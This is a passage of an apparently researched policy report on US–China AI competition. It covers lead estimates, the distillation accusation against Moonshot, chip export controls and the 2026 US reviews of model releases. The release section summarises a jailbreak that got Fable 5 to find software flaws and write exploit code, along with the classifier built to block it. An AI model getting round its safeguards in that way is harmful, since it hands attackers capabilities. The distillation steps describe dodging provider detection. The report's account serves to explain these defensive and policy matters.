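Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported none of them. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted more Safe play at 90 percent. ⁠Players' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict Unsafe play either, although the researchers had expected it to.

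In a 10 percent version, added later, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for the players' backgrounds and the influence of two players in the same race on each other. The groups also differed: 69 percent of players in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

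The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival's last move. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to 65 percent. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the odds of playing it again were 2.7 times as high if the rival had also played Unsafe.

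Being behind had a smaller effect. After both players played Safe, each step that a player was behind multiplied their odds of playing Unsafe next by about 1.3, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent.

The paper's title therefore overstates the effect of falling behind. That effect is barely significant, and it loses significance when the researchers leave each player's first choice out of the regression. It also appears only after both players have chosen Safe. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to play it again. The evidence that players copy their rivals is stronger but not conclusive. The researchers had planned in advance a regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by only 1.3, and the effect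 just misses significance.

Supporters of racing want a country to gain a lead and then be careful. A player in this game can do that by playing Unsafe once and then Safe for as long as the rival also plays Safe. Players who were ahead tended to keep playing Safe if both sides had just done so, which fits this hope. But players who had just gained ground by playing Unsafe did not become more careful as their lead grew. This may be because reckless people are more likely to get ahead. Giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start would show whether the lead itself changes behaviour.

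### How well the theory fits

Fernández Domingos and Han compared their results with a model in which players imitate whoever earns more. When earnings strongly influence imitation, the model predicts that players will almost always choose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 or 60 percent and almost never at 90 percent. People showed no such drop. The researchers got a reasonable fit only by making imitation 200 times less sensitive to earnings and adding more random changes of strategy. With that much noise, the model can reproduce the averages, but it explains little about why people chose as they did.

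The tendency to copy a rival fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which rivals can respond to each other, better than Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which they can't. After every round, the players saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk, information that governments lack. These conditions favour mutual restraint, but the players still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up can play Unsafe without risk and collect the extra 1.4 points. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, this rule also makes it worthwhile to lose on purpose. A player who starts with Safe and then copies an always-Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and never faces the setback. A real laboratory in second place has no such protection, and few governments that believe they are in a race for supremacy would regard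 second place as the safe option.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, which Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote, reported how seven language models played the game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

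The "extreme policies" in the paper's subtitle are the narrow ranges of behaviour that most of the models kept to. The researchers used software to group 760 sequences of play by similarity, and it found eleven common patterns. People followed all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly Safe patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two, both of which began with Safe moves by both players. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its sequences matched none of the patterns, so a model with a similar average to people doesn't necessarily play like them.

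The models also responded to risk in very different ways. This table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk, with the human figures covering the second round onwards:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the imitation model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
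| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Each figure for a language model comes from only ten races. Claude Opus 5, which the researchers tested separately, chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily as players were added, although more competitors usually increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' theoretical model. This is a weak test of the theory because the points for each round and the length of the prompt also change with the number of players.

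GPT-5-nano did seem to respond to falling behind in these larger races. It chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. But when the prompt described the head of its company as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading (63 percent). The researchers suspect that this is again due to selection, since a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in front.

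The description in the prompt mattered far more than position. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving executive raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulated race between language models may therefore mostly reproduce what its designers wrote in the prompt. The models may also follow the race poorly. When the researchers audited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, it correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move changed the state of the race.

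### From players to governments

The human experiment shows that a race can put pressure on people who have no quarrel with each other. The players were anonymous strangers with no ideology at stake, and their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices, yet they tended to move fast when their rivals did. If governments have the same tendency, it would worsen the security dilemma between the United States and China.

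The size of the effect is almost no guide to how Washington or Beijing would act. A player could win about £2 from the race, and a setback harmed nobody else. People may gamble more freely with £2 than officials would with their country's survival, but officials may also fear defeat much more than these players did, so the effect could be larger or smaller among governments. Each player had at most two minutes to decide and could not consult advisers, negotiate or sign an agreement. The follower also could not copy the leader's work, which real laboratories do.

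### Experts playing states and companies

Role-playing games include much of what the experiment leaves out. In *Intelligence Rising*, which academics have been developing since 2019, players sit around a table with cards and dice and act as governments and companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), the first paper to describe the game, presented it as a way to explore plausible futures, find critical decisions and teach people about AI strategy.

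*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but found it hard to keep them robust. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) treats the project as support for the fear that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

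The games are more useful for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. Facilitators can notice a problem that a simple experiment would never produce, such as a treaty that fails after a cyberattack. But their experience is less reliable than a log of every choice. The designers' beliefs about AI also shape the rules, so a race that ends badly in the game may partly reflect how dangerous they made racing.

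The research organisation RAND has run hundreds of simulated AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which participants advise the American president on how to respond to two developments. They first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

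Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or obstructing China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. The two groups had heard the same news, so the news alone can't explain their disagreement. Predd and colleagues found that people who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Aschenbrenner disagrees with Prasad and Welch on the same point.

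Rich Girven of RAND describes these sessions as part of a "growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI. They record how participants argue and where they hesitate. But all six runs began with a Chinese sprint, so they cannot show how much more cautious the advice would have been without one. The participants' advice also depended on whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage, and they wanted the government to be able to find that out quickly.

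## How large the American lead is and what narrows it

In the summer of 2026, the lowest estimates of the American lead were a few weeks, and the highest was the six to nine months that Sacks gave in June. A country nine months ahead can pause development for a while and stay in front, but one only a few weeks ahead could lose its lead during a single review that paused development. Even measurements of the same public models disagree, because researchers choose different tests and count from different dates.

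### Counting back to an equal model

The usual way to measure the lead is to take the follower's best model, find the leader's first model that scored at least as well, and count the days between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparing models from different years. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 scored 368.

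The measured lead depends heavily on the dates chosen. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 23, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, but Raschka counts from November 4, when the company published the trained parameters. The same model was 52 days behind on the first date, 64 on the second and 93 on December 3. By this measure, the lead grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so comparing models on the day their parameters came out is fairer. On that basis, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

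Other indices give similar results. On the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or eight points, behind since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at five points on September 1, which would be about ten weeks at roughly two points a month. Mozilla also used data from METR to compare the length of tasks the models can complete, and found that open models were 4.4 months behind.

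These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they only approximate the gap between China and the United States. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but Amazon released one called Ergo in December that was 175 days behind the frontier. The figures also exclude Chinese models whose parameters are kept private.

### Two months behind or eight

The American government tests AI models itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model performed like American models that were only two months old.

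CAISI uses a method borrowed from school examinations, treating each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into a score on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

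The gap depends heavily on the type of test. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent, so these tests were too easy to separate them. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions they have never seen.

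CAISI works for one side in this contest, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and others have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A government deciding how long it can safely pause should probably give more weight to the private tests, because a rival that has only learned to pass well-known tests is further behind than its scores on them suggest.

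The lead also differs from one ability to another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from the previous December in overall ability but one from February in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

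Comparisons of public models can also miss the leader's best model. CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected partners could use. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. The American lead was 20 points among public models and 36 points with Mythos Preview included. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, but no outsider has published tests of them.

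A government that delays releases makes this error larger. If it holds an American model in review for a month, the lead looks a month shorter in public comparisons, even if the laboratory's research has not slowed. Officials could then mistake their own delay for a sign that the rival is catching up, and conclude that reviews have become too risky.

### From three years to "weeks"

According to Chow, some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese developers then narrowed the lead by following American advances quickly and improving their algorithms.

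On some tests, China's DeepSeek had nearly caught up with OpenAI by the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* averaged four tests from that period and found that DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But these tests reveal little about the advance in reasoning that OpenAI had made with o1 in September, which DeepSeek did not match until R1 the following January. A fixed set of tests can therefore show a near tie just after the leader has advanced in an area they don't measure.

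R1 led some observers to expect that China would soon catch up. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but CAISI's tests still showed an American lead of about eight months in the spring of 2026.

Then, in July, Kimi K3 and a new Alibaba model led Chow to write that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The measurements do not support "weeks". Raschka's method puts K3 about three months behind, and government tests of K3's hacking ability found a large gap. Chow's impression probably came from K3's headline scores, which rivalled those of American models in coding and reasoning, and from its release only about five weeks after Claude Fable 5, the most powerful model that Anthropic sold. But the time between the two releases would measure the lead only if K3 had matched Fable 5. Raschka's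 method instead counts from when an American model first reached the level that K3 achieved.

The gap that news reports described in November was mostly a forecast. In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the American lead was three to six months and could grow to nine if they could no longer distil American models at all. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, repeated this estimate from the technology publication The Information. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, also warned of a gap of up to nine months and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

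| Date | Model | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | None in particular | 3 years or more | Experts, cited by Chow |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 130 days | Raschka |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | "Weeks" | Chow |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 95 days | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
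| Forecast | Future Chinese models without distillation | Up to 9 months | DeepSeek researchers, cited by Parekh |

The table does not show a steady trend, because the sources used different tests. Another comparison suggests that the lead grew in the autumn. On the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis scale, the best open model was three points behind the leader on September 1. In October, K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but by December 4 it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). However, Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests from version to version, which may account for part of the increase.

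### Kimi K3 and the accusation against Moonshot

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it one of the largest models from any Chinese developer. Moonshot AI's technical description of the model, *Kimi K3*, explains part of how the company keeps it affordable to run. Much of the network consists of 896 specialised parts called experts, and only 16 of them, plus two that are always active, process each piece of text. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model on the tests that CAISI ran in November 2025.

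A week after K3's launch, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model, but far behind the best American models. In tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

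The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A follower that is months behind can therefore still have a model that is dangerous to weakly defended companies, and once the model's parameters are public, no government can withdraw it.

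On July 22, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, which Nvidia may not sell to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan (2026) reports in *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios considered this a breach of American export rules.

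The accusation about chips has some support. Parekh summarises reporting by The Information that most of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centres outside China, and that these were vital to training K3. It is less clear that this broke the law. Parekh describes renting chips in Southeast Asia as legal by design, and the United States did not require licences for it until November. That would not make it legal to buy restricted servers.

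AI researchers quickly disputed the accusation of distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes some calling it "political" and "reckless". They objected that the White House had shown no proof, and also that copying a model's outputs is not theft because nobody holds copyright in them. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the timeline that the accusation implied. He wrote that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, which would mean Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

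Xian's dates omit Fable 5's first release. According to Raschka, it came out on June 9, the American government then suspended it for a couple of weeks, and it returned on July 1. Moonshot could therefore have collected Fable's answers for about three weeks in total, spread over five. That is still too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the beginning, but it may be long enough to improve a nearly finished one, because developers usually add this kind of training at the end. Moonshot could also have distilled older American models for much longer.

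The company has not published enough for outsiders to settle the question. Nvidia, which offers K3 to its own customers, lists the size and sources of the training data as undisclosed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This would make sense, since the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests and so give a copier few good examples. But K3 would also be weak at hacking if its developer had put less effort into it. Fable's outputs may have helped K3, but they can't explain most of what it can do, and the White House has not shown that they helped at all.

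### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a developer needs only the ability to send it requests:

1. The developer collects a large number of requests, such as programming problems, that cover the abilities it wants its own model to learn.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers. It may use many accounts so that none attracts attention.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running each program and keeping only those that work.
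4. It trains its own model to predict the saved answers piece by piece. If the model gave the correct next word a 5 percent chance, training adjusts its parameters to make that chance higher.

After enough examples, the weaker model starts to solve new problems in a similar way, which saves its developer much of the trial and error of finding good solutions. But a copier cannot learn from the answers how the stronger model is built, so it still has to design its own model and find the chips to train it. Moonshot, for example, could not have learned from Fable's answers how to arrange 896 experts.

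On September 8, three US security agencies extended the accusation to much of the Chinese industry, accusing six companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is common, and American companies also use it, typically to make smaller versions of their own models. But Anthropic and OpenAI forbid using their models' outputs to build a competitor in their terms of service.

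Reuters' sources also disagreed about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The DeepSeek researchers' estimate falls between these views. They estimate that the American lead, now three to six months, would grow to nine if Chinese developers lost access to American outputs, which would make distillation worth three to six months to China. The researchers know their own methods well but can only guess at what American laboratories have not released.

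### What the accusation implies about caution

If Kratsios is right about Fable 5, Moonshot could collect the model's answers only while Anthropic offered it to the public. Those answers would have given Moonshot worked examples that it could not have produced itself. During the June suspension, Moonshot could continue its own research, but it would have done that anyway. If the accusation is true, wide release helped Moonshot more than the government's caution did, and releasing models faster would give it more to copy.

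Distillation also affects how much a pre-release review shortens the American lead. In the earlier example of a 30-day review, the follower learned nothing from the leader, so the leader lost a month of its released lead. A follower that relied entirely on copying would have to wait for the release too, so its next model would also come a month later and the released lead would not change. Chinese companies also do their own research, so the review would shorten the released lead by somewhere between zero and a month, provided that the American laboratory keeps developing during the review.

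A delay can't stop distillation, however, because copying starts as soon as the model comes out. Keeping the model private for good would stop it, but the developer would lose the revenue. Parekh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say the two companies' models now leave a statistical fingerprint in the text they write and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. If the DeepSeek estimate is right, such measures could add several times as much to the lead as a 30-day review takes away, but only if they stopped distillation completely.

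### Counting chips

If Chinese laboratories could copy less, they would need to do more of their own research, which export controls are meant to slow. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) studies one of China's largest AI data centres to see how far the controls have held the country back. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, built the centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

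Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, used satellite photographs to count the cooling units on and around the buildings. They estimated how much heat these units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them seemed to be running. Using records of Huawei's sales, Cottier and Bye estimated that they held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.

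A 910C does about 76 percent as much work as an H100, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times as much as an H100. Horinger therefore has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

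The difference in total chip production is even larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Electricity constrains China less than chips do. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap. The figure for China is uncertain, since published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

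China can be only a few months behind in its best model despite having so few chips of its own, partly because its companies rented or smuggled Nvidia chips and partly because copying an advance takes less computing than discovering it. A single model also needs only a fraction of a country's chips. The shortage has more effect on how many experiments researchers can run and how many customers companies can serve. RAND expected the American advantage in computing power to matter most in transforming the economy. A government considering a pause can use the number of chips to help estimate how fast China could move on its own once it had copied what it could.

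### Whether export controls can keep the lead

Since Washington introduced export controls in October 2022, the American lead has shrunk from about three years to a few months. Nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have moved with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, so the shrinking lead does not show that the controls failed, though it seems to count against them. The controls also had large gaps. Smugglers brought chips into China until an American crackdown about a year ago, and companies then turned to renting chips abroad.

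The Commerce Department moved to close the second route in November 2026. Parekh reports that data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now need a licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million plan to use Nvidia's current Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Chinese companies can still try to rent through intermediaries, and can pay people to produce the training data they used to get by distillation.

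Chinese AI developers can also buy domestic chips, but these are unlikely to fill the gap soon. One constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei matched Nvidia's memory supply by smuggling in ten times what it gets domestically, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power. Software is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

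There are signs that China can train large models without imported chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. That model would be about a third the size of K3. Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve. In Gan's model, a rival that replaces copying with equally fast research of its own leaves the leader less time to pause. Epoch AI's projections suggest that China can't do this in the next few years, but they are much less informative about the 2030s.

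After the accusation against Moonshot, Nvidia's chief executive argued that America should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. His company had an obvious interest in selling to China, although it announced in November that it was halting all sales there. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for continued controls. It estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. If the estimate is right, approving those exports could undo years of restriction.

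Export controls are a better-supported way than racing to keep a margin for caution, since the gap in chips is large and the controls do not require American laboratories to hurry. But they work slowly. The November rule gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, so Chinese companies may keep using some of them until mid-February 2027. Models trained on those chips could come out months later, and until then a narrow lead in the benchmarks would be weak evidence of whether the rule is working.

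## Release controls in the United States in 2026 and what they cost in time

In the spring and summer of 2026, when the United States led China in AI by three to eight months, its government began to hold back American models. The delays it ordered, requested or planned for ranged from 13 to 30 days per model. They mainly affected customers, while research at the laboratories largely continued.

Anthropic restricted a model before the government had any rule about it. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports that the company tightly limited access to Mythos because of fears about cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic released the next version in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with much stronger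 safeguards, and anyone could buy it. Both were released on the same day, so this kind of restriction denied ordinary customers some abilities without delaying their access.

### The order of June 2

On May 5, CAISI, the government's testing centre, made voluntary agreements with several leading developers to see their models before release, according to the consulting firm EY. Trump called off the May 21 signing of a first version of his order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, PBS reported.

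He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, twelve days later. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's guide, the government had originally proposed a 90-day review and cut it to 30 days. Fenwick and Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describe a process that works like this:

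1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials set the threshold through classified tests.
2. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.
4. The partners use the model for a while, and a public release typically follows.

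The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. If the partners then had exclusive access for 13 days, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer, the total would be 43 days. Not all of that would be extra delay, because the companies already test their models before release. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6, and Anthropic spent the weeks before Fable 5's launch testing its safeguards with the American government and others. A government review that runs alongside this work delays a release only if it takes longer than the company's own tests.

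The order describes the review as voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading that part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Grant defended the order on these grounds in *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order Impacts AI*, arguing that it energised the government while leaving industry "unshackled". Fenwick points out, however, that many developers have a reason to cooperate because the federal government is a major customer. Developers gained a stronger reason to cooperate ten days after the signing.

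### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the US government sent it a letter barring every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers but kept its older models available.

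Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government did not publish it. The fullest public account therefore comes from Anthropic, the company subject to the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

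Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same attack code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, the order did not keep this ability from China, because a Chinese company already offered it. The government may have had other evidence, but it has not published any.

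Anthropic built a new classifier to get the order lifted. A classifier here is a small AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the limit would still not reach anything dangerous. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and continued to do so after the ban ended. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

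The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, two weeks after the shutdown. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

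Anthropic had predicted on June 12 that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". No halt followed, but the prediction went untested because the government never applied the standard to everyone. The company did not object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wanted a law to set out a clear and transparent process based on technical facts.

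There was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so even a good process might have struggled with this one. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun to draft a scale with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
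- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain, but it might score high on discoverability, since Anthropic first described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Officials who cared most about discoverability could have reached a different conclusion from Anthropic's. Lifland thinks such disputes are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

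### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), published on June 25, called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day by releasing a preview to a small group, and gave the government the participants' names. The company said it believed in broad access and expected a general release "in the coming weeks".

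CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration had lifted the restrictions by July 8. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported, so the public waited 13 days longer than the partners.

OpenAI said that a staggered release was not its preferred method, and that companies and the government were working without the concrete standards the June order called for. The objection applies to both of that month's restrictions. Officials were deciding case by case which evidence would be enough, and companies could not plan for the wait because nobody had set its length. But the release of GPT-5.6 went more smoothly than that of Fable 5. The government raised its concerns before the launch, the partners could use the model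 during the tests, and OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product from people already using it.

### The framework that the government kept private

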